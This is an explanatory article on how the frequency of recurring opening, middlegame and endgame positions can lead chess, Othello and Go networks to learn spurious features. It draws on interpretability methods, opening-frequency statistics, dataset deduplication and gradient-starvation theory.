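# How frequent opening, middlegame and endgame positions create spurious features in board-game neural networks

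## Board-game networks, their features and what makes a feature spurious

A neural network that plays board games learns from a very large number of positions, each with a target such as the result of the game. Training adjusts the network until its estimates come close to the targets. Suppose a chess network rates a position highly for White because the white king stands on g1. The king reaches that square when White castles kingside, a special move that puts it behind a row of pawns. In ordinary games a king on g1 is usually safe, so the estimate is usually right. But the square itself gives the king no protection, so if the pawns in front of it are gone and Black's queen and rook attack along the open files, the king may be in serious danger. A network that relies on the square will then overrate White's chances.

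This example is invented. Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks contain such features and whether the frequency of familiar positions causes them. The answer depends partly on the network's inputs and what its training rewards.

### Networks with search, without search and without a board

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search procedure that tries out possible continuations before choosing a move. For chess, the network takes in a stack of 119 grids of 8×8 numbers. Most of them mark where the pieces stand in the current position and the seven before it. The rest give the side to move, the castling rights, the number of moves without progress and the total number of moves played. The network outputs a probability for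 each possible move, **p**, and a number, *v*, that estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The part that produces the move probabilities is called the policy network, and the part that estimates the result is called the value network.

AlphaZero's training games come from self-play, meaning that the program plays both sides. Before each move the search runs 800 simulations, which the network's own outputs steer towards promising moves, and the share of visits that each move receives forms a second set of probabilities, **π**. When the game ends with result *z*, training reduces the loss

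(*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²,

where the last term merely keeps the network's parameters θ small. The value network thus learns to predict who won, and the policy network learns to imitate the search. King safety appears nowhere in the formula. Any property of the position that lowers the loss will do.

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, follows the same scheme with a newer architecture. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes its network as a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 109 million parameters and a separate internal representation for each of the 64 squares. Leela ordinarily receives past positions as well as the current one, but that paper and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) both use a copy fine-tuned to take only the current board. This matters when looking for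 memorised openings, because a network that receives the last few positions could use them to recognise a line of play, while the fine-tuned copy can use only the current arrangement of pieces.

A network can also play without search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a very strong search-based engine, estimate the moving player's chance of winning after each legal move in every position. This gave 15.3 billion training examples. Their transformer reads the position as a string of characters, again including a move counter, and predicts which of 128 bands Stockfish's estimate falls into. It plays by rating each legal move and choosing the best. It reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. Stockfish's estimate depends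 almost entirely on the position, so it is a cleaner training target than the game result AlphaZero uses, which also depends on every later blunder.

Researchers often turn off search in engines that normally use it, because search hides the network's mistakes. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Leela's policy network alone scored 2292 Elo (the usual scale of playing strength), while Leela with 400 simulations per move scored 2858.

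In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, on lists of Othello moves without ever giving it the board. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 grid, and each move must trap one or more enemy discs in a line, which turns them over. The model has one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and it outputs a probability for each possible next move. One version learned from about 80% of some 140,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. Neither version received any reward for winning. On games outside the training set, the top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on random games and 5.17% of the time for the one trained on championship games. Li and colleagues also trained a network on games that excluded one of the four possible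 first moves, and its error rate on ordinary test games was still only 0.02%. Memorizing whole move lists can't explain that result, but the network could still rely on many smaller regularities.

### How researchers look for a feature

A network converts its input, layer by layer, into long lists of numbers called activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in those numbers. The network may represent it with one neuron or with a direction, which is a weighted sum of many neurons' activations that rises and falls with the property.

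When researchers already have a property in mind, they can test for it with a linear probe. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. A simple concept is 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complex concepts, such as king safety, came from the hand-written evaluation in an older version of Stockfish. For each concept, they fitted a weighted sum of one layer's 16,384 activations to the concept's values and tested the fit on held-out positions. For Stockfish's overall score, the probe explained more than 75% of the variation after ten layers of a well-trained network. They also ran the probe on the raw board input to check that the network's computation had added something. In a separate test, they ran it on random targets.

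Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require researchers to choose in advance which features to look for. It is a second network that rebuilds an activation vector *x* as a sum *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, where the *d*'s are a large learned dictionary of directions and nearly all the coefficients *a* are zero for any one position. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active coefficients. Someone then reads through the positions on which a dictionary entry is active and tries to say what they have in common. This is the weak step, because several labels can fit the same positions. If an entry responds mostly to middlegames in which White has castled, "king on g1", "king safe" and "middlegame" all fit.

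Neither method shows that the network uses what it represents. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it, and that testing on held-back positions doesn't help if the two also occur together in those positions. A king-safety probe that fits well on human games may instead be detecting which square the king is on. Probes can also detect structure that didn't come from training. When Li and colleagues probed an untrained Othello-GPT for the contents of each square, a linear probe was wrong on 27 to 29% of squares, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty".

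Testing whether a network uses a feature requires changing the network's internal computation. Ablation means switching off a neuron, a feature or a connection, usually by setting it to zero, and comparing the outputs. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, cut a single connection between two squares inside Leela during a mate-in-two puzzle, and the probability of the correct move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Li and colleagues instead edited Othello-GPT's activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped, then checked whether the predicted legal moves changed to match. Their results indicate that the board representation can influence the output.

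Interventions that edit the board to change one feature can change others too. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that can't move without exposing its king to check, where no edit to the board can remove the threat to the queen without changing something else. Editing the activations directly avoids this problem, but may put the network in a state that no real position produces, where its output means little.

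### A definition of spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one with no causal link behind it. Machine-learning researchers use the term more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, found that researchers judge a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, holds on new data, matches what a human would use, or does social harm. Bell and Wang also point out that a non-causal correlation can be reliable. The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, so each predicts the other well.

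For board games, holding on new positions is the standard that fits. Likeness to human thinking would be a poor one, since an engine can rely on a pattern no human uses and be right. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made the idea exact. They compare several "environments", that is, several distributions from which the data might come, and call a relation invariant when the expected target, given the feature, is the same in all of them. Applied to a game, a feature is spurious if it helps to predict the target in the training positions but

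E_train[target | feature = *h*] ≠ E_new[target | feature = *h*]

for some value *h* that occurs in both sets, where the new positions obey the same rules as the old ones.

A castled king's square can predict the score differently in two sets of positions even when king safety is worth the same in both. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that White averages 0.6 points a game with a safe king and 0.2 with an unsafe one, whichever square it stands on. If 90% of the kings on g1 are safe in the training games, the expected score given "king on g1" is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. In a collection of attacking puzzles where only 40% are safe, it is 0.36. The difference comes entirely from how often the square and safety go together. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a formal definition of the same split, in which the target's dependence on the invariant part stays fixed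 across environments, while the distribution of the spurious part given the invariant part varies.

The relationship between a spurious feature and the target can change too little between training sets to be noticed. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, one variable causes the target and another is a noisy effect of the target. Predicting from the cause gives a coefficient of exactly 1 in both training environments. Predicting from the effect gives about 0.95 in one and 0.98 in the other, which looks nearly as stable, but the prediction fails completely if someone changes how the effect arises. The relationship between a king on g1 and a network's target could likewise differ very little between two databases of ordinary tournament games.

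Taken literally, the definition is very strict. Even a count of the pieces leaves out most of the position, so the expected value for a given count will shift a little between any two collections of games. Only the full position, with the side to move and any special rights, fixes the value under perfect play. In practice, whether a feature is spurious has to depend on the size of the shift and the choice of new positions. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) limits the term to correlations that fail under "natural" shifts, and gives a green stop sign as an example of an unnatural one. Chess960, which shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start, seems natural enough by that test, but a legal position with nine white queens is more doubtful.

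### Lookup, phase and co-occurrence features

The castled-king feature is a co-occurrence feature because it responds to an arrangement that usually accompanies the property that matters. Frequent positions could create two other kinds of spurious feature.

A lookup feature responds to one particular position or line of play, like an entry in a table. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6, the opening moves of the Ruy Lopez, White's bishop is under attack and usually retreats to a4. A network could store that reply without computing anything about bishops. The stored move is correct in that exact position, as it is for a human who has memorized the opening, and changing the surrounding games doesn't make it worse. The feature does harm when it responds too broadly. If it also fires when there is a black knight on c5, the stored move puts the bishop on a square where the knight can take it for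 nothing. Lookup also needs positions that recur. Ruoss and colleagues found that 14.7% of the boards in their fresh test games were already in the largest training set, most of them from the very start of the game.

A phase feature, such as a "clock neuron" in the Othello work, responds to how far the game has gone, whatever moves the players chose. Chess players keep the king out of the centre in the middlegame and bring it there in the endgame. Most of the pieces have usually gone by move 45, so a network could raise its rating of a central king as the move count grows. It would then overrate a central king in a long game with both queens still on the board. AlphaZero and the Lichess network receive the move count as an input, and Othello-GPT can get it from the length of the move list.

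The move number does carry real information, some of which comes from the training set-up. McGrath and colleagues capped AlphaZero's self-play games at 512 plies (a ply is one move by one player), and Silver and colleagues scored chess games that ran over their limit as draws. Under such a rule, a position at ply 505 in which White has a forced win in ten moves counts as a draw. A network that learned to predict a draw there would match its training games but misjudge the position under the normal rules of chess. Hardly any game gets that far, so the error would have almost no effect on the network's overall performance.

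A feature can therefore be sound on one set of positions and spurious on another, and there is a measured example involving king safety in Leela. Sandmann and colleagues read off which move each layer of the policy network would choose. They collected 8,648 tactical puzzles in which some intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. In 68.3% of them, the network had replaced the solution with a quiet move. Its late layers give increasing weight to the safety of its own king, and Sandmann and colleagues attribute the failures to a preference for safe play that is sensible on the training distribution. They infer the link to the training distribution. They think the puzzle positions most likely never occurred in training, but they give no count. The training target does not seem to be at fault, because when they ran Leela's self-play search on these puzzles, it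 visited the correct move most often in 99.4% of them.

The last layer makes the network's answers worse on those puzzles, but it greatly improves play in whole games. In matches between layers, moves read from the second-to-last layer scored 1670 Elo, while moves from the complete network scored 2268.

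## How often the same positions recur in the opening, middlegame and endgame

Whole games and tactical puzzles favour different features because they contain different positions. Whole games are very repetitive at the start. Every ordinary game of chess begins from the same position. If games last 80 plies and a training set includes the position before each ply, the starting position makes up 1.25% of the samples. Most players choose from a handful of first moves, so the positions after one ply are also very common.

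Later in the game, whole positions seldom recur, but parts of them do. In middlegames, the same pawn formations and castled kings recur with the other pieces on different squares. In endgames, the same material recurs, for example a rook and a few pawns on each side, and so do common placements, such as a rook behind an advancing pawn. A spurious lookup feature could therefore form only if the exact position recurs, whereas a spurious co-occurrence feature needs only the arrangement to recur. Researchers have counted exact positions and move sequences fairly thoroughly but have much less data on arrangements.

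### A worked example from Othello

In Othello, Black has four legal first moves and White has three replies to each, which makes 12 sequences of two plies. Brobecker (2006), in *Number of possible Reversi games at the end of the n-th ply*, gives exact totals for longer sequences. Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million random games. Dividing 20 million by the total for a given length gives the average number of times each sequence of that length occurs.

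| Plies played | Possible sequences | Average occurrences in 20 million games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5,000,000 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,666,667 |
| 3 | 56 | 357,143 |
| 4 | 244 | 81,967 |
| 5 | 1,396 | 14,327 |
| 6 | 8,200 | 2,439 |
| 7 | 55,092 | 363 |
| 8 | 390,216 | 51 |
| 9 | 3,005,288 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 24,571,284 | 0.81 |

The total for ten plies depends on whether a pass, which a player must make when they have no legal move, counts as a ply. The figure in the table comes from Egaroucid, an Othello program, and counts a pass as a ply. If a pass does not count as a ply, the total is 24,571,420. Brobecker gives 24,571,056, perhaps because he leaves out lines with a pass. These differences are far too small to affect the averages.

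Some sequences occur more often than others even in random play. There are 56 three-ply sequences, 14 for each first move, and since 14 isn't divisible by three, the three replies to a first move can't all allow the same number of third moves. If the generator picks each move at random from the legal ones, a sequence that passes through positions with few legal moves will come up more often than one that passes through positions with many.

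Still, the averages show how quickly move sequences stop repeating. If all ten-ply sequences were equally likely, about 56% of them would appear at least once in the 20 million games. At twelve plies, the figure would be about 1%. A full game lasts about 60 plies, so for most of it the network is continuing a sequence that wasn't in its training data. The network could store the replies to every eight-ply opening, but they wouldn't help it much later in the game.

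The set of championship games is much smaller, with about 112,000 used for training, or an average of 0.29 games for each possible eight-ply sequence. Expert players favor certain openings, so the popular ones recur many times and most of the others never appear.

Positions recur more often than move sequences because two sequences can reach the same position by playing the same moves in a different order, which players call a transposition. Symmetry adds to the repetition. For example, Othello's starting position stays the same after a half-turn of the board or a reflection in either long diagonal, so the four possible first moves are equivalent by symmetry.

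In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) announced a computer proof that perfect play leads to a draw. As part of the work, he listed the positions with 50 empty squares, which arise after ten discs have been added to the original four. He counted symmetrical positions as one and left out positions with no legal move, which gave 2,958,551 positions, or about one for every 8.3 ten-ply sequences. Symmetry accounts for a factor of roughly four and transpositions for most of the rest. In 20 million games, each of these positions would occur 6.8 times on average, while each ten-ply sequence would occur less than once.

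How much a network can gain from this depends on its input. Othello-GPT receives only the moves, and a mirrored game consists of different tokens. Li and colleagues removed one first move from the training games in one test, and noted that the remaining games could still reach some of the same boards by another route, but that the network never receives a board directly. But it does build an internal representation of the board, so its later layers might still treat two transposed sequences as the same case.

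### The popularity of chess openings

Chess players choose their openings deliberately, so an average over all possible sequences would mean little. Blasius and Tönjes (2007), in *Zipf law in the popularity distribution of chess openings*, measured the actual frequencies. They took 1.4 million games from a database called ScidBase, kept up to the first 40 plies of each, and counted how many games began with each sequence of moves. Let *S*(*n*) be the number of sequences with which exactly *n* games begin. For sequences of all lengths together, they found a power law,

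*S*(*n*) ∝ *n*^(−α), with α ≈ 2.

The fitted exponent was 2.05, so sequences that begin 200 games are about a quarter as numerous as sequences that begin 100. Equivalently, the popularity of the *k*-th most popular sequence is roughly proportional to 1/*k*. This is Zipf's law, which also describes word frequencies in ordinary text.

The exponent is different if we look only at sequences of one length, and Blasius and Tönjes explain why with a simple model. Take one game and the group of games that have followed the same moves so far. At each ply, some of the group play a different move and leave it. In the database, the distribution of the fraction that stays did not depend on how far the game had gone. If that fraction is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the group shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per ply (as a geometric average), and 1.4 million games are down to one after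 about 14 plies. For sequences of *d* plies in a database of *N* games, the model gives an exponent of

α_*d* ≈ 1 + (*d* − 1) / ln *N*.

This is about 1.2 at four plies and 2.1 at sixteen, which agrees well with the measured values. The equal-likelihood assumption is only approximate. The measured fractions tend towards 1, so real groups last somewhat longer than the model predicts.

The exponent passes 2 at about 15 plies. Before that, a small number of popular openings account for most games. At 12 plies, for example, the most popular 23% of openings contain 80% of the games. Beyond 15 plies, most games follow sequences that are individually rare. Blasius and Tönjes point out that repeated splitting produces this change by itself, so it doesn't mean that players start to behave differently. The size of the database, *N*, barely matters because the formula depends on its logarithm. With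 10 million games, the exponent would still pass 2 at only about 17 plies. Collecting more games therefore won't make exact repetition common in the middlegame.

Human habit explains some of the repetition. *A study of memory effects in a chess database* (2015) notes that many recorded games share their first moves because those openings are well documented and players consider them good. *Weiqi games as a tree* (2015) found the same kind of distribution in Go openings, again with an exponent that rises with the number of moves.

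A similar power law appears without human players. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained AlphaZero agents from scratch on small games, including Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to complete a line of pieces. They counted board positions, so different move orders that led to the same position were counted together. The frequency of the *n*-th most common position fell as 1/*n*^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0, which is close to what Blasius and Tönjes's result implies for a ranked list. Even uniformly random moves gave a similar curve. The cause seems to be that every game starts from the same position and then branches. Some early positions will therefore be common whatever players prefer, though their preferences affect which ones.

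Strong programs can be even more repetitive. The developer of Egaroucid starts test games from many different positions because games from the initial position keep following the same line. Self-play can also narrow a program's openings.

### What removing duplicates does to a chess dataset

A training set does not have to keep these frequencies. ChessBench, which Ruoss and colleagues built from 10 million Lichess games, contains about 530 million boards after they removed duplicates. The starting position occurs in all 10 million games but only once among those boards. Each of its 20 legal moves is a separate training example. The largest network was trained on 2.67 passes through the data, so the starting position accounted for about 53 of its roughly 41 billion examples.

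In their smaller training sets, duplicates build up as the number of games grows. The number of distinct boards per game falls from 59.2 with 10,000 games to 57.5 with 100,000, 55.3 with a million and 53.0 with 10 million. Acher and Esnault (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, report a similar ratio from a separate project, with 270 million distinct positions from almost 5 million games.

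These figures allow a rough estimate of the share of boards that Ruoss and colleagues removed as duplicates. Their thousand test games contain an average of 62.8 distinct boards per game. If the training games were about as long, 10 million of them held at least 628 million boards. Since 530 million remain, at least 16% would have been duplicates. The true share must be higher, because the test games also share their first few positions, which the count of distinct boards includes only once.

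They don't break the duplicates down by phase, but two of their other figures give some indication. The 14.7% overlap between the test games and the training set, mentioned earlier, comes to about nine boards per game. For the starting positions of 10,000 tactical puzzles, the overlap was 1.33%. Puzzles usually begin after the opening, so the lower figure is consistent with exact repeats being rare in later phases. It is an imperfect measure, though, because puzzle collections select unusual positions and mix middlegames with endgames.

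How often a position recurs also depends on what counts as a duplicate. After 1.d4 Nf6 2.c4 e6, the pieces stand exactly as they do after 1.d4 e6 2.c4 Nf6. But Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* that the text string for a ChessBench position includes a count of plies since the last capture or pawn move. That count is 0 in the first case, where Black has just moved a pawn, and 1 in the second. Ruoss and colleagues say only that they removed duplicate "board states". If they compared whole strings, they would have kept both records, and the network would have seen the same arrangement twice with different counts.

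Removing duplicate positions still leaves repeated structures in the data. Suppose White castles kingside at ply 13 and doesn't move the king or its three pawns until ply 60. The game then contains 48 distinct positions with the same castled king. Removing duplicates takes away most of the incentive for a network to learn a lookup feature in the opening, but a feature such as "king on g1" would still have plenty of training examples.

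### Repeated structures and repeated endings

A new position can share its structure with a common one. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, by Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), uses this to sort test positions by familiarity. Its familiar positions each occur at least 1,000 times in the Lichess Masters database and come mostly from well-studied openings. For less familiar ones, Pleiss and colleagues play ten random moves for each side from the start and discard any position found in the database. The remaining positions are new but usually keep some of the normal material balance, piece development and pawn structure. For the least familiar positions, they place the kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

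This shows that exact positions and structures can recur at different rates, but it doesn't show how often real middlegames repeat a given structure. Positions after twenty random plies are also not typical middlegames. The published counts are of boards or move sequences. To count pawn formations, researchers would first have to decide how much of the board belongs to a formation. Few chess players would doubt that middlegames repeat structures, but how often they do so is largely unmeasured.

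The one direct count of an unusual piece set comes from Mészáros and colleagues, who searched ChessBench for boards that can arise only after a pawn has promoted, because a side has more pieces of one type than it started with or has two bishops on squares of the same colour. These made up 0.43% of the boards and came mostly from late in the game. A network thus has hardly any examples of some endgames to learn from, such as those with three white queens, while others, such as a rook ending with a few pawns, are standard.

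Neumann and Gros found that exact positions become common again near the end of checkers and Oware, a game in which players capture seeds from a row of pits. Captures empty the board, so the number of possible arrangements grows at first and then shrinks, and many games reach the same few endings. In Oware, nearly all of the hundred or so most frequent positions come from the opening, but just below them in the ranking, the share of late positions jumps from zero to more than 80%. Connect Four and Pentago have no such group of frequent late positions, because players keep adding pieces and there are very many ways to fill the board.

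Chess and Go don't converge like this, according to Neumann and Gros. A game of Go usually ends with many stones on the board, and checkmate can come with most of the chess pieces still in play. But some chess endings have few enough possible positions that the same ones can recur exactly. Two kings and one white pawn allow fewer than 400,000 positions, counting both sides to move, compared with the 530 million boards in ChessBench. With a rook and four pawns on each side, the number is far larger. A network could therefore conceivably learn a feature that looks up exact positions in the simplest chess endings. In other endgames, only the material and typical piece placements could recur.

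### Shared results and features that hardly vary

Two further properties of game records can mislead a network even if no position occurs twice. The first is that consecutive positions in a game differ by only one move, and all positions in the game have the same target if the network is trained to predict the result. Ten million games of 80 plies contain 800 million positions but only 10 million results. A network could then lower its training error by recognizing which game a position came from. DeepMind had this problem with the value network of AlphaGo, its Go program.

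ChessBench labels each position with its own Stockfish estimate instead of the result shared by every position in the game. Neighbouring positions still resemble each other, so a random split would have left many test positions with near-copies from the same game in the training set. Ruoss and colleagues avoided this by taking their test games from a different month.

The other property is that strong players all try to obtain the same advantages. Buro (1995), in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, ran into this while fitting the evaluation function of his Othello program Logistello. He modelled the probability of a win as

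*P*(win | *x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*β)),

where *x* lists hand-designed features of the position and β gives their weights. The obvious training data would be games between experts. But experts know the important features and keep them favourable, so these features hardly change from one position to the next, and Buro argued that statistical methods would give them only small weights.

In the earlier castled-king example, players score 0.6 points a game with a safe king and 0.2 with an unsafe one. If a fraction *p* of the kings are safe, knowing which ones reduces the mean squared error by *p*(1 − *p*)(0.6 − 0.2)². This reduction is 0.04 when half of the kings are safe, but about 0.003, roughly thirteen times less, when 98% are, even though king safety is worth just as much in each game. A plain regression with enough data would still find the right weight. With limited data, the estimate becomes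 very uncertain, and a method that penalizes large weights will tend to push it towards zero.

Buro's solution was to use lower-quality games. Over two years, early versions of Logistello and another program, REV, played about 60,000 games covering all seven-ply openings, most of which gave one side an advantage. The programs had only five to ten minutes of thinking time and sometimes made big mistakes, such as falling into traps that lost a corner. Buro considered these errors necessary because the value of a corner could not be estimated from the games without them. But the errors also made the final results less reliable as labels, so he had the programs solve positions exactly from 20 moves before the end, later corrected obvious errors with longer searches, and passed the corrected results back up the tree of games.

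Newer datasets share this problem to different degrees. Othello-GPT's random games contain plenty of bad positions, and its championship games presumably far fewer. ChessBench rates every legal move, and most legal moves are not advantageous. A network trained on these ratings learns what happens when a player weakens the king for no reason, but only for positions one ply away from a real game. A board that takes several such moves to reach may still be unfamiliar.

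Buro also noted that accurate weights for each phase require many positions. The right weights in Othello change as the board fills, so he grouped positions by the number of discs. Since almost every move adds one disc, a game passes through each disc count only once, and 60,000 games supply at most about 60,000 positions for any one count. Buro fitted adjacent groups together to smooth the data and to balance wins and losses. This gave each fit more positions, but each fit then included neighbouring positions from the same game.

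## How training turns repeated positions into detectors

A position's frequency matters because training minimizes an average over samples. If *p*(*x*) is the share of samples in which position *x* occurs and ℓ(*x*) is the network's error on it, the training loss is

*L* = Σₓ *p*(*x*) ℓ(*x*).

Adding a feature that changes the network's output only in some positions lowers the loss by the share of samples in which the feature is active, multiplied by the average error it removes there. A feature that helps a little in half of all samples can therefore lower the loss more than one that helps a great deal in one sample in a thousand. The size of this reduction does not depend on whether the feature would also work outside the training set.

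### An invented example and a measured one

Suppose a network has to decide whether White's king is safe, and two features could help. In this invented example, a detector for a familiar configuration is right in 95% of familiar positions but only 50% of rare ones, while a general principle about attackers and defenders is right in 88% of both. If 90% of the training positions are familiar, the detector is right in 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5% of them, so it is more accurate than the principle. On an even mix of familiar and rare positions, it is right in only 72.5% and is less accurate than the principle. The two are equally accurate when the familiar share *f* satisfies 0.95*f* + 0.50(1 − *f*) = 0.88, which gives about 84%.

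A large network doesn't have to choose. If it used the detector in familiar positions and the principle in rare ones, it would be right 94.3% of the time. But the detector has already reduced the reward for learning the principle. To a network that can only guess, the principle is worth 38 percentage points. To one that has the detector, it is worth 3.8, because it helps only in the rare tenth of positions. (This assumes that the principle can't correct the detector's mistakes in familiar positions.)

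In the AlphaGo project, the input that most improved prediction of human moves improved play less than another input that did not improve prediction. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained policy networks on different sets of inputs to predict the moves of strong human players. Given little more than the colours of the stones, a network predicted 47.6% of the moves in the test set. Adding the number of turns since each stone was placed raised this to 54.7%, and then adding each group's liberties, the empty points next to it, did not change it. In games without search against AlphaGo's own policy network, adding the ages of the stones raised the share of wins from 25% to 30%, and adding liberties raised it from 30% to 38%.

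The win rates have no margins of error, but the pattern recurred when Silver and colleagues averaged each network's output over the eight rotations and reflections of the board. With this averaging, adding liberties raised accuracy by 0.1 points and the win rate from 32% to 42%. The ages of the stones probably help because people often reply close to the last move, a regularity of human games that applies in nearly every position. Liberties follow from the rules and determine which stones are captured, but they may change the most likely human move in far fewer positions.

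### How one feature can starve another

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps, using the gradient of the loss to find the direction that lowers it fastest. Once one feature has removed most of the error, the gradient is small, so other features that could have removed the same error develop slowly or not at all. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*.

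They analysed a small network that sorts examples into two classes. Its loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Every example of the first class contains feature A, and a fraction λ of them also contain feature B. Neither feature occurs in the second class, so B is a perfectly reliable sign of the first. Two things hold B back. Fewer examples contain it, and in those that do, A has already removed much of the error. Suppose training stops when the network gives every example of the first class a probability of at least 1 − δ. Under some simplifying assumptions, an example that contains only B then gets a probability of at most

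1 / (1 + (δ/(1 − δ))^λ).

If a tenth of the examples contain B and training stops at 99% confidence, the network's confidence in B can reach at most 61%. Training to 99.99% raises this limit only to 72%. For B to reach 99%, the network's confidence in A would have to come within about 10⁻²⁰ of certainty. This would practically never happen, because the underlying score grows more slowly than the logarithm of training time.

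Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained an ordinary image network on photographs of cats and dogs after brightening all the dogs and darkening all the cats. The network classified every altered test image correctly, but only 43.2% of the unaltered ones. They attribute this to the brightness cue being more frequent than cues such as whiskers. Brightness is also very easy to measure, so the experiment can't separate the effect of frequency from that of simplicity.

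Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) gave a later and more general analysis in *Gradient Starvation*, which assigns each feature a strength *s*. If *n* examples share a feature of size *a* and have nothing else in common, then *s*² = *na*², so a feature can be strong because it is prominent or because it is frequent. They proved that when two features partly overlap, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. In a demonstration with two curved groups of points, they moved the groups just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, and the network then used only the horizontal coordinate. Penalizing the size of the network's outputs helped, but longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training) did not.

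The proof treats a very wide network as if its output were linear in its weights. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't explicitly show the gradients shrinking during training. The paper also mentions a rival explanation, based on the finding that training methods that don't use gradients also tend to find simple solutions, perhaps because far more settings of the weights produce them. If so, a network could learn a simple detector instead of more complex ones without the simple detector shrinking their gradients.

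LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, avoided the linear approximation. In their problem, the right answer depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither input predicts it alone. Similarly, a bishop in chess can attack a pawn only if both stand on squares of the same colour. A third input matches the right answer in most of the training examples, and the network learns this shortcut first, exponentially fast. If the share of exceptions shrinks quickly enough as the number of inputs grows, the trained network gets nearly all the ordinary examples right and nearly all the exceptions wrong, even with enough data to learn the relation if the shortcut were absent. If the share of exceptions stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the relation but also keeps the shortcut.

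Frequent repetition isn't always enough to make a network learn a spurious feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a network learns the spurious feature first when that feature is both frequent and stronger than the real one. In a board game, then, a common arrangement is most likely to displace a principle when the network can also detect the arrangement more easily than the principle.

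### What happens as training continues

Cross-entropy also has an effect in the other direction, because it shifts the remaining gradient toward positions where the detector fails. In a yes-or-no problem, if the network gives the right answer probability *q*, the gradient with respect to its logit has size 1 − *q*. Suppose that 90% of positions are familiar and that *q* starts at 0.5 everywhere. Familiar positions then contribute 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the total gradient size, and rare ones contribute 0.05. If a detector raises *q* to 0.99 in the familiar positions, their contribution falls to 0.009, while that of the rare ones stays at 0.05. The total falls from 0.5 to about 0.06, consistent with gradient starvation, but most of it now comes from the rare positions.

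A value network that learns from game results benefits less from this. The best estimate for a balanced opening position is 0, but each decisive game ends in +1 or −1, so familiar positions keep producing large errors. The errors cancel on average, but they add noise to the weaker signal from rare positions.

In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) tested whether the remaining push can lead a network away from a shortcut. They trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. They varied the share of the 16,384 training examples on which the shortcut gave the right answer, and trained 30 networks of each type. The shortcut gave the wrong answer on all 2,048 test examples, and a network succeeded if it answered all of them correctly in at least one check during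 training. The table gives results for their smallest and largest networks.

| Shortcut right in training | Successes, one layer and one attention head | Successes, two layers and two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

A strong shortcut trapped the small networks but seemed to help the larger ones. When 90% of the examples followed the shortcut, the average gradient from the exceptions was about 9 times as large as that from the ordinary examples in the one-layer networks, and about 17 times as large in the two-layer networks, though the second figure varied widely between runs. In the one-layer networks, there were nine times as many ordinary examples and the two groups' gradients pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, so their totals nearly cancelled and longer training wouldn't change the network. Chou and Hoang suggest that the larger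 networks could use the signal from the exceptions to reorganize their attention, but they haven't tested this by intervening in training.

Another odd result is that the larger networks never succeeded at 50%, where the shortcut was useless. Something other than the shortcut must have made the task hard for them. In a version with three possible answers, where chance is 33%, a two-layer network succeeded in 93% of runs when the shortcut was right 15% of the time and in 90% when it was right 50% of the time. It never succeeded when the shortcut was right 33% of the time. Imbalance in either direction helped, so the result doesn't depend on a large majority of familiar cases.

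Neither study establishes which outcome to expect in chess. Chou and Hoang kept the share of exceptions at 10% or higher, and in their task the exceptions always contradict the shortcut. In the invented example, the detector is still right in half of the rare positions, so training on them penalizes it less consistently. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem covers a share of exceptions that shrinks towards zero. In chess datasets, exceptions can be a small share of the positions but still numerous. ChessBench, for example, has more than two million boards that can arise only after a promotion.

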